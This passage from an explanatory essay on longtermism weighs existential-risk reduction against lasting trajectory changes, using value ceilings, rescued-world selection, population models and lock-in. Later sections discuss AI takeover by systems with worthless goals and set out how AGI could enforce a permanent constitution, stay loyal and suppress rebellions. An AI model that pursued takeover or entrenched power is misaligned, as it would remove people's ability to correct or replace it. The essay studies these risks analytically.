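Perhaps a near-best future is easy to reach because value has a ceiling. The example in *Beyond Existential Risk* is bounded total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a function that always increases but never passes a limit:

V = f(Σ vᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the wellbeing of person i, and f might be the hyperbolic tangent. If total wellbeing is 3 on some scale, V is 0.995. For a civilisation with a million times as much wellbeing, V would be only about half of one per cent higher. Nearly every large and happy civilisation would be close to the maximum of 1, and extinction would be far below it.

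Many people find it intuitive that there is a ceiling on how good the future could be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a future in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live in freedom, with a restored natural world and very little suffering. By their own common-sense intuitions, a 0.1% chance of some other future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction would not be better than a guarantee of this one, however good that other future was. A ceiling also eases a persistent difficulty for expected-value reasoning by limiting how much anyone should give up for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

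But the ceiling on value must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it, and high enough that the present world is still far below it, since otherwise humanity would have little left to gain from a long future. A ceiling also makes what we should do now depend on how much value exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations. If there are many happy aliens, the universe is already near the ceiling, on the flat part of the curve. Any difference humanity could make would be small compared with the total, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range. Someone who believes in a ceiling might therefore have to act almost as though there were none, except that she would care more about losses than gains.

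MacAskill and Assadi also argue that there is no corresponding limit on how bad a future can be. They imagine a future in which the whole solar system supports beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Someone can let this happen or take a gamble that will either end civilisation painlessly first or produce a hell with ten times as many victims. It seems reasonable to take the gamble only if the chance of the larger hell is below about one in ten, which means treating the larger hell as roughly ten times as bad as the smaller one. If so, bad futures could differ enormously in value, and making one less bad would be a large trajectory change.

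A low upper limit on how good the future can be, with no lower limit on how bad it can be, also threatens the case for survival. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If one happy solar system is close to the upper limit, a hell that used all of them could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Survival would then have a negative expected value if the chance of that hell were greater than about one in 10²².

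A reader of *Against Maxipok* thought that vast numbers of lives with negative wellbeing were very unlikely, because people who would rather be dead could end their lives. He made an exception for suffering that someone creates deliberately as a threat. This is a fair point about free people, but it doesn't apply to beings whom someone else keeps alive, and a "very unlikely" outcome could still be far more probable than one in 10²². A defender of the ceiling would do better to accept a floor as well. The two limits could then be symmetrical, and survival could still be worthwhile. But the defender would have to say that once one sufficiently large hell exists, a second hardly matters.

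### The best uses of resources

Even if value has no ceiling and societies don't converge, the best uses of resources might be vastly better than all others. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". For a hedonist, it might be the computation that generates the most pleasure per joule. In that case, a civilisation would have to fill its territory with valorium to achieve more than a tiny fraction of the possible value.

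To make this precise, they compare likely uses of resources by efficiency, meaning the value produced per unit of resources. They divide the uses with positive value into those at least 90% as efficient as the best and those that are less efficient. Their claim, called Extremity of the Best, is that the average efficiency of the second group is less than a thousandth of that of the first.

How good the future would be depends on what future people are likely to make. Most possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that alone doesn't show that the future would be. Most possible arrangements of metal aren't cars, yet car factories reliably produce cars.

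Human experience gives mixed evidence about how intense pleasure can be. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described a few seconds before an epileptic seizure as worth ten years of life. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure does too. Both patterns could hold if pleasure increases slowly within one kind of experience but differs enormously between kinds, such as eating ice cream and holding one's newborn child.

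MacAskill and Assadi also ask people to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral life for the rest of the ten years. Three days is a little under a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the full ten years apparently doesn't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best moments of their life. But people may be unable to imagine how good that experience would be. Natural selection favored intense pain more than intense joy, because an animal can lose its whole reproductive future in minutes and can't gain anything comparable so quickly. Minds designed for happiness might therefore feel more intense joy than any human has felt.

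They end up agnostic about whether the best uses of resources are far better than other likely ones, and are even less sure if value consists in something other than pleasure. One reader of *Against Maxipok* was more confident that the best uses are far better. He thought most future value depends on whether humanity reflects thoroughly on morality, and on what share of resources people then use according to the results. Without such reflection, he expected the future to achieve little more than zero value, because getting even a few important questions wrong could lose almost everything.

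If he is right, the distinction between survival and trajectory change looks strange. A future worth less than a thousandth of the best is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so MacAskill and Trammell would count it as an existential catastrophe. A free and happy civilisation that lasted a billion years without making valorium could be such a future. Work to improve its values would then count as raising S, and m would be close to 1 because of how the terms are defined. A funder would be wrong to conclude from this that she should work only on extinction and AI takeover.

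*Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) invited EA Forum readers to ask Fin Moorhouse about the *Better Futures* essays. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned against treating a future as empty because it achieves only a small share of the best feasible value. He wrote that our own world without its harm and pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, but all its joy, freedom and discovery would be real.

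### Dividing the future among groups

MacAskill and Assadi raise an objection that applies even if Extremity of the Best is true. Different groups might control different parts of space, and only some of them might make valorium. If those groups held 30% of the resources, the future would achieve about 30% of the possible value, and raising their share to 31% would add about one percentage point. The same applies to a person who spends part of her wealth on doing good and the rest on herself. A one-point gain is far too small to count as preventing an existential catastrophe, but if S is 80%, it would be worth 0.8% of the best feasible value.

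The objection is weaker if value has a low ceiling, because even a small share of resources might come close to that ceiling. This holds only if the other groups create nothing terrible.

One reader replied to *Against Maxipok* that dividing resources finely enough would support Dichotomy. Suppose each group has an even chance of making valorium. Two groups of equal size would achieve 0%, 50% or 100% of the possible value, while 10,000 independent groups would achieve between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time. Nearly all surviving futures would then be about equally good, so the main task would be to avoid extinction before the division.

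Averaging removes most of the luck, but not the effect of anything that influences all the groups together. If a moral tradition that spreads before settlement raises each group's chance from 50% to 51%, the average rises by one point, however many groups there are. The reader also thought that the average would be hard to influence, which Dichotomy requires. How hard it is to influence depends on how much the groups inherit from a common source, such as a founding treaty or the AI systems they all use.

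### Uncertainty, and comparing moral theories

No one knows whether societies will converge, whether value has a ceiling or how good the best experiences could be. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this uncertainty counts against Dichotomy. Someone who gives some credence to Dichotomy and some to a view on which value is widely spread should give some probability to intermediate futures. But being unsure which of two clusters the future will fall into is no reason to expect something between them. Moorhouse similarly pointed out in the discussion thread that if you don't know who will win an election, you don't conclude that everyone will win and share power.

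The effect on m can be large. Suppose the food programme has an m of 1 if Dichotomy is true and 5 if it is false, and a funder thinks the two are equally likely. If the stakes are the same either way, her overall m is 3. Even if she were 90% confident in Dichotomy, it would be 1.4.

The result changes if more is at stake when Dichotomy is true. Suppose surviving futures, and therefore the prevention of extinction, would be worth 1,000 times as much if Dichotomy is true as if it is false. With even odds that it is true, m falls to 1.004, because nearly all the expected value comes from the case where the programme has no trajectory impact. The size of the multiplier would then depend on how to compare value between rival moral theories, and philosophers have no agreed method for doing that.

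MacAskill and Assadi consider whether each argument for Dichotomy could justify such high stakes. Someone might link convergence to moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and add that less is at stake if there are none. MacAskill and Assadi reply that realism doesn't imply convergence, because people might fail to find those truths, or might find them and not care. A reader of *Against Maxipok* rejected the claim that less is at stake if realism is false. Many philosophers who deny realism still hold that we ought to help the poor, and would say so even about a world where nobody cared about them.

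A ceiling on value gives even less reason to expect high stakes. MacAskill and Assadi examine five methods of comparison, and none implies that the best futures are better if value has a reasonable ceiling than if it has none.

Extremity of the Best is harder to dismiss. One method of comparing theories treats the difference between two ordinary outcomes, such as the actual world and one in which someone avoids stubbing a toe, as equally large on every theory. A theory on which the best futures are far better then has far more at stake, and it may dominate the calculation even if it is improbable. Another method treats the difference between a worthless outcome and the best possible one as equally large on every theory, which removes the extra stakes.

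MacAskill and Assadi argue that the stubbed-toe method leads to absurd results. If a theory on which the best uses are 1,000 times better than the rest can outweigh a more likely one on which they are ten times better, then a theory on which they are 100,000 times better can outweigh both. Unless each more extreme theory gets less than a hundredth of the credence of the one before, which would be hard to justify, the expected value has no finite limit and each theory is outweighed by a more extreme one. A defender of Dichotomy could answer that strong longtermism already gives great weight to unlikely but enormous futures. That gives longtermists a reason to take the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that the stubbed-toe method is right.

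### What could replace Maxipok

One reader objected in a reply to *Against Maxipok* that showing that better actions exist does not necessarily help people find them. He had argued against a strong form of Maxipok while roughly accepting Dichotomy, because he thought other rules of thumb might work better in practice. He wanted evidence that pursuing the suggested alternatives does more good, on average, than following Maxipok.

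In the discussion thread, one participant objected to another possible replacement, aiming for a near-best future. The *Better Futures* essays compare such a future to a small island that is hard to reach. He preferred to think of society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters, and wanted to improve the ship. He argued that if we will probably miss the island anyway, it would be better to make reliable improvements along the way.

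Moorhouse agreed that trying to maximise the chance of a great future could be a mistake, for example if it meant concentrating power and hoping that whoever held it would choose well. He regarded both Maxipok and aiming for great futures as approximations to maximising expected value, which people should use only where they are accurate. In the S × F model, there is no general reason to prefer either approach. Improving a guaranteed future from 5% to 6% of the best feasible value does as much good as a roughly 1% chance of replacing it with the best feasible future.

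He hoped the two approaches would usually recommend similar actions, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power. The participant replied that the approaches can conflict. According to the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the ideal.

### Which futures a rescue saves

If surviving futures differ in value, it matters which of them a project saves. Trammell raised this in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018), seven years before the *Better Futures* essays. He imagined that we are unsure whether people can become permanently peaceful or will always return to war and torture. An asteroid is equally likely to strike in either case, so deflecting it saves an average world. Preventing nuclear war disproportionately saves the violent worlds, because nuclear war is more likely in them. If violent worlds are worse than nothing,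 the danger of a final war is a safeguard, because the war would end those worlds before they got worse.

The two-state example in Forethought's supplement puts numbers on this idea. With two equally likely states, one well run (an F of 19% and a 2% risk) and one badly run (an F of 1% and a 38% risk), a rescued world has an expected F of only 1.9%. This figure applies to a project that prevents the same proportion of catastrophes in both states. Other projects could lower the average risk by just as much and do far more good, or less:

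| How the project lowers the average risk from 20% to 19% | Cut in the well-run state | Cut in the badly run state | Gain, as a share of the best feasible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in well-run worlds | 2 points | 0 | 0.19% |
| By the same amount in both | 1 point | 1 point | 0.1% |
| By the same proportion in both | 0.1 points | 1.9 points | 0.019% |
| Only in badly run worlds | 0 | 2 points | 0.01% |

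Asteroid defence is like the second row. A treaty that only cooperative governments would keep might be closer to the top row. Food reserves could be useful after a volcanic eruption, which is about equally likely in any kind of world, or after a nuclear war, which is more likely in a badly run one. A price per basis point doesn't show this difference, because all four projects remove 100 basis points.

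A well-run world would also last longer after a rescue than a badly run one. If each world's risk stayed constant from century to century, the well-run world would last another 49 centuries on average, and the badly run one another 1.6.

Several readers doubted that the argument is much use in practice. One replied to Trammell that the value of the future depends mostly on broad considerations, such as agents' tendency to seek what makes them happier, so it rarely matters which world we save. Trammell accepted that a full analysis might support that conclusion but thought someone should do the analysis first. Another reader pointed out that much of the danger from nuclear weapons comes from accidents, which reveal little about human violence. Trammell conceded that preventing nuclear war might then differ little from deflecting asteroids. In 2022 Lukas Gloor wrote that he often used this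 kind of reasoning when comparing longtermist projects but wasn't sure it had ever led him to a useful conclusion.

The correlation could also run the other way, if very efficient AI algorithms would make both a takeover more likely and the future more valuable. Suppose that with such algorithms the risk of takeover is 30% and a surviving future is worth 100 units, while without them the risk is 10% and a surviving future is worth one unit. If both cases are equally likely, three quarters of the futures saved by preventing a takeover are in the high-value case. The average saved future is then worth about 75 units, compared with an overall average of 50.5.

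That makes a rescue about 50% more valuable. If the two cases are equally likely and neither has negative value, this effect can at most double the value of a rescue, whereas saving mainly bad worlds could reduce it almost to zero. The upward effect could be larger if the high-value case were improbable. MacAskill and Trammell keep the best feasible future fixed when comparing rescued worlds with the average, because otherwise F could rise just because the best feasible future had become less good.

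### Replacement by another civilisation

Saving humanity is less valuable if something else might replace us, and how much less depends on the kind of catastrophe. MacAskill and Trammell consider aliens who would use some share of our resources if we weren't here, use them as well as we would, and split them evenly with us if we met.

Suppose aliens would put half of the resources to good use if humanity went extinct. If humanity survives, it splits that half evenly with the aliens, so humans use three quarters of the total and aliens use one quarter. All the resources are then in use, but half of them would have been anyway, so survival is worth half as much as it first seemed. MacAskill and Trammell's formula would put the reduction at a quarter, because it subtracts only the quarter that the aliens lose and omits the quarter that humanity has to share with them.

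An AI system with worthless goals could be worse than extinction, because it might spread through space and take resources that aliens would have used well. If it spread as far as humanity would have, aliens would keep a quarter of the resources and the rest would be wasted. On the same assumptions, preventing an AI takeover like this is therefore worth 1.5 times as much as preventing extinction.

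A takeover by a worthless AI that spreads would make Earth-originating life harmful to the universe rather than merely worthless. It would therefore fall outside the narrow band around zero that MacAskill and Trammell count as existential catastrophe. Their definition would treat it as survival, so preventing it would count as improving F. They don't want to win the argument for trajectory change by relabelling AI safety, so for this comparison they set zero at the level of value that would follow such a takeover.

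### If the expected future is bad

F is an average, so a small chance of something terrible can make it negative. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 99% chance that the future is worth 10% of the best feasible value and a 1% chance that it is ten times as bad as the best feasible future is good. F is then 9.9% − 10%, or −0.1%, so saving humanity would do harm in expectation, even though the future would almost certainly be good if humanity survived.

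Improving F would still do good, for example by making the terrible outcome less likely, but m becomes hard to interpret. If a programme has an existential impact of −1 unit and a trajectory impact of 3 units, its total value is 2 units and its m is −2. In the world government example, a negative m meant that the action was harmful, but this programme is worth carrying out.

Moorhouse said in the discussion thread that he and MacAskill had left negative futures out of the essays to keep the argument focused, and that they didn't consider such futures very unlikely in absolute terms. One participant expected our descendants to be so different from us that the future should be neutral in expectation. Moorhouse replied that this depends partly on whether a good future has to preserve recognisably human values. Some people think it does, while others hope for radically different and better successors.

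The average future might also be good even if the average rescued future is not. In the two-state example, suppose F is −1% instead of 1% in the badly run state. F still averages 9% across the two states. But 95% of rescued worlds are badly run, so the expected value of a rescued world is 0.95 × −1% + 0.05 × 19%, which is zero. If the badly run state were any worse, halving the risk in both states would do harm, while asteroid defence would be almost as valuable as before.

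This gives some reason to favour projects that make the world safer by making it better. One reader of Trammell's post proposed getting people to take the interests of more beings seriously. Trammell agreed, adding that success would probably lead to fewer wars and that the worlds it saved would disproportionately be good ones.

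## Which trajectory changes last

Even if futures in which humanity survives differ greatly in value, a trajectory change must last to matter much for the far future. Some changes matter less the longer the future is, even if nothing undoes them.

### Four ways to change the curve

Ord analyses four idealised changes to v(t), the curve of humanity's value over time. An advancement moves the whole future curve earlier, so humanity reaches every later stage sooner. A speed-up compresses the curve, so 101 years of progress take 100 and 1,010 years take 1,000. A gain raises the curve by the same amount at every moment, and an enhancement raises it by the same percentage.

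| Change | New curve | Added value if humanity's end date is fixed | Added value if faster progress also brings the end forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement by δt years | v(t + δt) | (v(τ) − v(0)) × δt | −v(0) × δt |
| Speed-up by a factor γ | v(γt) | (v(τ) − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | −v̄ × (1 − 1/γ) × τ |
| Gain of δv | v(t) + δv | δv × τ | the same |
| Enhancement by a factor γ | γ × v(t) | (γ − 1) × v̄ × τ | the same |

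Here τ is the length of the future, v(0) is the value of humanity per year today, v(τ) is its value per year at the end, and v̄ is its average value per year. The formulas for advancements and for speed-ups with a fixed end date are approximations for small changes.

The end date matters because an advancement skips a stretch of the curve near the start. If something outside humanity's control fixes the end date, such as the death of the Sun, humanity gains an extra stretch at the end to replace the one it skipped. It gains no extra stretch if it ends itself, for example with a dangerous technology that it now invents sooner.

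All four changes can also run in reverse, which is how a disaster would usually cause them. Suppose a famine delays progress by ten years, and humanity would otherwise spend nearly all of the next million years at ten times today's value. The delay replaces ten years at the higher level with ten at today's, a loss equal to 90 years at today's level. The whole future is worth ten million such years. If the chance of survival is 80%, the delay is as bad as adding about 0.07 basis points of existential risk. If the future lasts a billion years instead, the loss is the same size but is equivalent to only about 0.00007 basis points.

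Reducing existential risk becomes more valuable as the future gets longer, but an advancement does not. Multiplying the chance of survival by a factor γ adds (γ − 1) × v̄ × τ, the same as an enhancement by γ. With a million years ahead and a long plateau, advancing everything by one year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much more achievable, because a one-year advancement might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

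The gain from a change that adds a fixed amount of value each year grows with the length of the future but not with its average value. Preserving a species might be such a change. If it adds 1% of this year's total value each year, and the average future year is 1,000 times as good as this one, it improves the future by only 0.001%.

Whether the benefit of a speed-up scales with both the length and the value of the future depends on the shape of the curve. If humanity eventually reaches a plateau, a speed-up only gets it there sooner. The average value approaches the final value as the plateau gets longer, so the benefit stops growing with the length of the future. In practice, a speed-up then works like an advancement.

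That leaves enhancements as the strongest rival to reducing existential risk, but they have to be contingent, meaning that the improvement would never have happened otherwise. Ord considers this a serious challenge. Most discoveries, like Edison's light bulb, would have come later anyway. The agricultural revolution happened independently in at least five places, so it didn't depend on any one of them. A reduction in existential risk meets this condition more easily, because an existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition. Ord thinks enhancements are most likely to meet it if someone improves humanity's guiding values before they become locked in.

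### Washing out

Many people think that only extinction makes a predictable difference to the distant future. They accept that wars, dictatorships and moral reforms can affect centuries, but think that other events eventually overwhelm those effects. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this view persistence skepticism.

Scepticism about whether trajectory changes last, if correct, also undermines the long-term case for preventing an AI takeover. An AI system that killed everyone might go on to build a civilisation of its own, so preventing a takeover would mainly affect who runs the future rather than whether civilisation continues. A consistent sceptic would want to preserve some civilisation of human origin, including one run by AI, and *Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that she would have no long-term reason to work on making AI share human goals. Someone who thinks a takeover would make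 the next billion years worse already accepts that an event this century can predictably change the quality of the future. She could still believe that human-run futures are all much alike compared with AI-run ones, but that would be a separate claim.

Persistence is a matter of degree, and a simple model can illustrate how much it matters. Suppose that, after this century, civilisation ends with probability *h* per century. A permanent improvement adds one unit of value in each century that civilisation exists, starting with the first. Its expected total is

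1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … = 1/h

Now suppose the improvement also has a probability *w* of disappearing in each century and never returns. It reaches the next century only if civilisation survives and the improvement does too, so its expected total is 1/(h + w − hw). As a share of the permanent benefit, that is

h / (h + w − hw)

If h is 0.1% and w is 1%, the share is about one eleventh. The food programme's m would fall from 5 to about 1.4 if its benefits faded at this rate.

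| Chance per century that civilisation ends (h) | Share kept if w = 0.1% | Share kept if w = 1% | Share kept if w = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.001% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

In a future with very little risk, a change must be almost permanent to compete with preventing extinction. A change that lasts 10,000 years on average would be extraordinary by historical standards, but in the bottom row it has only a thousandth of the value it would have if it were permanent.

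The least realistic assumption is that w stays the same forever. A new law might be easy to repeal for fifty years and then become impossible to repeal. In a long future, the chance that fading stops matters much more than the average rate of fading. Suppose a change has a 10% chance of becoming permanent immediately and otherwise fades at 1% per century. If h is 0.1%, the change has 18% of the value it would have if it were certain to be permanent. If h is 0.001%, it has about 10%, nearly all of which comes from the chance of permanence.

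### Risk in later centuries

Estimates of the value of reducing existential risk often treat the future after this century as safe. Thorstad (2023) objects to this in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Bostrom, for example, supposed that Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives over a billion years and concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million of them in expectation. Thorstad replies that this figure concerns cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in those billion years. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity must keep the risk in each century below about two in a million, but many longtermists put the risk this century at 15–20%. People today may be able to reduce this century's risk, but they have little control over the risk in the ten million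 centuries that follow.

If every century after this one carries the same risk h, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point without changing later risks adds 0.01/h centuries to humanity's expected future. That is ten centuries if h is 0.1%, but only five years if h is 20%. Thorstad applies this reasoning to a published estimate for a $250 billion programme that cuts biological risk by 1%. In one version of that estimate, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Assuming a total risk of 20% per century and counting only this century's reduction, he gets $35,000 to $100,000. He uses $100 as a rough benchmark for the best global health programmes.

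This criticism matters when choosing between biosecurity and malaria nets, because a net's benefit comes soon and barely depends on h. It matters much less when comparing survival with trajectory change. A permanent 1% improvement in the future is also worth about 0.01/h centuries, so raising h from 0.1% to 20% makes it 200 times less valuable. Both parts of the food programme's benefit shrink by the same factor, so m stays at 5.

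The cancellation is exact only if the change is permanent. If the change fades, a higher h raises m, because a civilisation with less time left has less time to lose the improvement. With w at 1%, increasing h from 0.1% to 1% raises the food programme's m from about 1.4 to 3, although the programme's total value falls.

Thorstad notes that defenders of existential-risk work can avoid most of the reduction in its estimated value by arguing that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. On that view the future is long, so survival is very valuable and a trajectory change that fades is worth little by comparison.

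### Population after a catastrophe

A catastrophe could have lasting effects by leaving fewer people. The usual argument for giving priority to preventing extinction depends on the population eventually recovering from any smaller catastrophe. Alexandrie and Eden tested whether it would recover in three models of how people decide how many children to have.

One way to compare disasters is to divide the percentage of lives lost in the long run by the percentage lost at once. Extinction scores 1, because both percentages are 100. A disaster that kills half of humanity also scores 1 if the population stays half as large forever, but scores close to 0 if the population soon recovers. The score is meant to measure cost-effectiveness. It assumes that governments already divide their spending so that an extra dollar would buy the same short-term benefit whichever danger it went toward. A donor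 who cares about the long run should then give to preventing the disasters with the highest scores. Real governments may be far from this balance, so preventing a disaster that scores 1 is not necessarily as good a use of money as preventing extinction.

Whether the population recovers depends on the model:

- In a Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster, each survivor has more land and other resources, so people have more children until the population returns to its old size. The score is below 1 and approaches 0 in a long future.
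- In a model where social norms determine family size, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway. A 50% loss remains a 50% loss until the norms change, so the score is 1.
- In the Barro–Becker model, which economists commonly use to study modern fertility, parents value both their own consumption and their children. A disaster makes workers scarce and raises wages. Higher incomes make children more affordable, but time spent raising them now costs more in lost earnings.

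Alexandrie and Eden found that, in the Barro–Becker model with standard parameter values, the population partly recovers if a disaster kills less than about 13% of people. If it kills more, the loss grows over time because the higher cost of parents' time outweighs their higher incomes. The score is highest for disasters that kill about 35% of people. They caution against concluding anything more than that some scores above 1 are possible.

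They are more confident about the long-run effect of disasters that destroy capital in the same proportion as people. If a nuclear war kills half of humanity and destroys half of all factories, machines and buildings, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages don't change, and in standard economic models neither does the number of children per family, so the population stays half as large as it would have been. A famine after a volcanic eruption would leave most factories standing, so its long-run effect is harder to predict.

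If such a loss were permanent, it could make m large. Suppose the example famine killed 10% of people, the population never recovered, and the value of the future was proportional to the number of people. Then the loss to surviving worlds would be 10% instead of 5%, and m would be 9.

But these models describe people who reproduce and earn wages much as they do now. Alexandrie and Eden recognise that Malthusian conditions could return if high-fertility groups come to dominate, or if AI systems multiply until they run out of energy or land. A civilisation that fills whatever space it can reach would not stay 10% smaller because of a famine a million years earlier. Alexandrie and Eden also acknowledge that these Malthusian futures might hold the most value, and so could account for most of the expected value even if they are unlikely.

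The effect on population therefore matters most if few people are still to be born. Thorstad cites demographers' projections that birth rates will settle below replacement and only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. In such a future, a famine that killed 800 million people could permanently reduce the number of future people by a noticeable fraction. In a future of 10²⁴ lives, a famine would need to affect something other than population size to make a noticeable lasting difference.

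### Institutions enforced by AGI

History partly supports the sceptics, since few political systems have lasted even a thousand years. MacAskill replies in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that past instability need not continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Political systems change because rulers die, their successors want different things, and rivals or new inventions overturn what earlier rulers built. Advanced technology could remove each of these sources of change.

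The most detailed account of how this could happen is by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Suppose a dominant power wanted to make a constitution permanent. It would need to do four things:

1. Record what the constitution means. Written rules are ambiguous in new situations, but a stored digital mind could be asked what it would decide. Error correction and copies in many places could preserve that mind almost perfectly.
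2. Build AGI systems that want to enforce the constitution, and give them control of the army and the police.
3. Keep those systems loyal as they learn. The institution could restart an untouched copy of the original mind for important decisions, let many copies vote, or regularly reset the systems that do everyday work.
4. Prevent anyone from overthrowing it. With far more loyal AI systems than its opponents had, it could watch for rebellions and rival weapons. It could survive volcanic winters by using energy sources that don't depend on sunlight, and it could leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

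Copying data is the easiest part because existing methods already work. The hardest technical problem is giving AGI the intended goals and keeping them fixed while everything else it knows changes. Finnveden and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to reliably give AGI the intended goals. Human values are mixed up with habits and intuitions that change with experience, and AGI's goals could be too. Finnveden and colleagues still think it more likely than not that an institution could almost eliminate unwanted drift that starts inside it. If people build AGI without being able to control its goals, they expect AI systems with other goals to take over. That would also be a lock-in, but it might count as an existential catastrophe, in which case it belongs under survival.

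Finnveden and colleagues' claim is about what is feasible. To predict that someone will do it, we must also assume that some group will become dominant and choose to bind the future. They accept that hardly any humans might want an institution they could never change. They also accept that people who reflect for long enough might end up with similar values, in which case only institutions that banned some kinds of philosophy could preserve very different values.

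MacAskill thinks people in power would probably try to entrench their views. He points to Mary I of England, who burned Protestants, and Elizabeth I, who soon afterwards outlawed the Catholic Mass. These examples show that rulers often want to do this, but Mary's attempt failed within a few years of her death. His example of the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, supports him better. A crusade killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. Eliminating an alternative permanently has often been easier than preserving one's own system.

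Lock-in might not require a single dominant power. Countries could lock in their own constitutions separately, or two countries could sign a treaty that AGI systems enforced in both, provided each side could verify the goals of the other's systems. Values might also stabilise without any plan if people stopped dying and no new inventions disrupted society.

No one has a reliable way to estimate how likely any of this is. *Beyond Existential Risk* presents a lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill expects about a third of the variance in the value of the future to disappear this century, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover. He gives arguments about the mechanisms but no calculation.

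### Claims on space

Lock-in could also happen without any one group ruling the others, if several groups divided up space and could each defend what they held. Almost all the resources that humanity could ever use are outside the solar system. The argument has these steps:

1. AGI makes technology advance so quickly that settling other stars becomes possible soon afterwards. MacAskill estimates that the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies as well. Each would carry an AGI and tiny robots that could build an industrial base.
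2. People divide the star systems among themselves. They might let whoever arrives first keep a system, sell systems at auction, or agree on some principle for sharing them.
3. Each group can hold its territory against a much stronger attacker. An attacker would have to cross enormous distances and hit targets light-years away. Defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds, or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker hoped to gain.
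4. The original division, or a division that develops from it through trade and gifts, lasts as long as the resources do.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, the claim that defence will still be stronger than attack when there is nothing left to invent. There is no direct evidence for this, and nobody now knows what weapons will exist then. Castles and trenches once gave defenders an advantage, but attackers eventually found ways round them. An attacker might also do better by persuading a colony's inhabitants or corrupting its AI systems than by sending a fleet.

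Secure borders also wouldn't guarantee that a group's values last. If the group claimed a thousand stars, its descendants might change their minds about how to use them. To prevent that, the group would need something else, such as an AGI-enforced constitution, very long lives, or the ability to choose what its descendants want. The argument from space therefore depends partly on the argument from AGI, though it shows how a lasting division of power could arise without a world government.

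The first groups to reach space might not even need to defend themselves. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country with a temporary technological lead could collect perhaps a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth from the Sun, and then outgrow every rival without fighting. The essay suggests delaying space settlement and restricting early claims. If governments agreed on such limits and kept to them, a temporary lead would be less likely to become permanent.

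### Short-lived changes before lock-in

For a change to last millions of years, it only has to survive until something makes it permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical dictator who can hold power for ten years but uses that time to secure another twenty. If AGI arrives during those twenty years, he can use it to stay in power indefinitely. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", because each period of control provides the means to secure a longer one. He suggests that the founders of the United States might be an example. Their constitution has preserved some of their values for over two centuries, and if the United States led the development of AGI, those values could shape what came next.

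Whether a change becomes permanent depends heavily on how soon a lock-in follows it. Suppose a famine makes a government more authoritarian, and this effect has a 50% chance of disappearing in each decade. The chance that it remains is 12.5% after thirty years and about one in a thousand after a century. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance of a lock-in exactly thirty years after the famine, which would preserve whatever kind of government existed then. The effect then has a 2.5% chance of becoming permanent. If a permanent effect would make m 5, a 2.5% chance of one makes it 1.1. Without the possibility of lock-in, the effect would last twenty years on average, and m would be almost exactly 1.

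These numbers are invented, but they show why a funder needs to know not just the chance of lock-in but also how long a disaster's effects would last before lock-in, and whether the people or systems that caused the lock-in would preserve those effects. For example, a dictator who came to power because of a famine would probably keep himself in power, but the designers of a new world constitution might look back on decades of emergency rule and decide to forbid it.

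A lasting effect must also be predictable to have a nonzero expected value. The famine might lead one country to abandon democracy and convince another that it needs stronger international institutions. If the famine were as likely to improve the locked-in values as to worsen them, and by as much, preventing it would have no expected trajectory impact through those values, however long they lasted.

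## How a catastrophe that humanity survives could change the values of advanced AI

If a famine that humanity survives is to make the far future predictably worse through the values that AGI locks in, four things have to be true:

1. The famine changes who holds power or what people value.
2. The change lasts until people settle the values of advanced AI.
3. The change passes into those values.
4. On average, the change is for the worse.

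Denkenberger has made this argument since his 2018 model of food crises. In an August 2025 comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he wrote that resilience helps the long-term future mainly by improving it and secondarily by preventing extinction.

MacAskill's version of this argument, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, is not limited to AI. He thinks a catastrophe might destroy existing democracies, and he expects the culture that followed to be less trusting, cooperative, impartial, and open to new moral ideas. For many risks, including pandemics, he considers a catastrophe that humanity survives far more likely than extinction.

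### Cooperation after war and scarcity

Studies of war mostly find that survivors become more cooperative, not less. Researchers usually compare people hit hard by a war with people in the same country who were hit less hard. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) brings together 16 such papers, on wars in Uganda, Burundi, Georgia, Nepal and elsewhere. People exposed to more violence tended to join more local groups and take on more leadership in their communities. They were also more generous in experiments where they divided rewards between themselves and an anonymous stranger.

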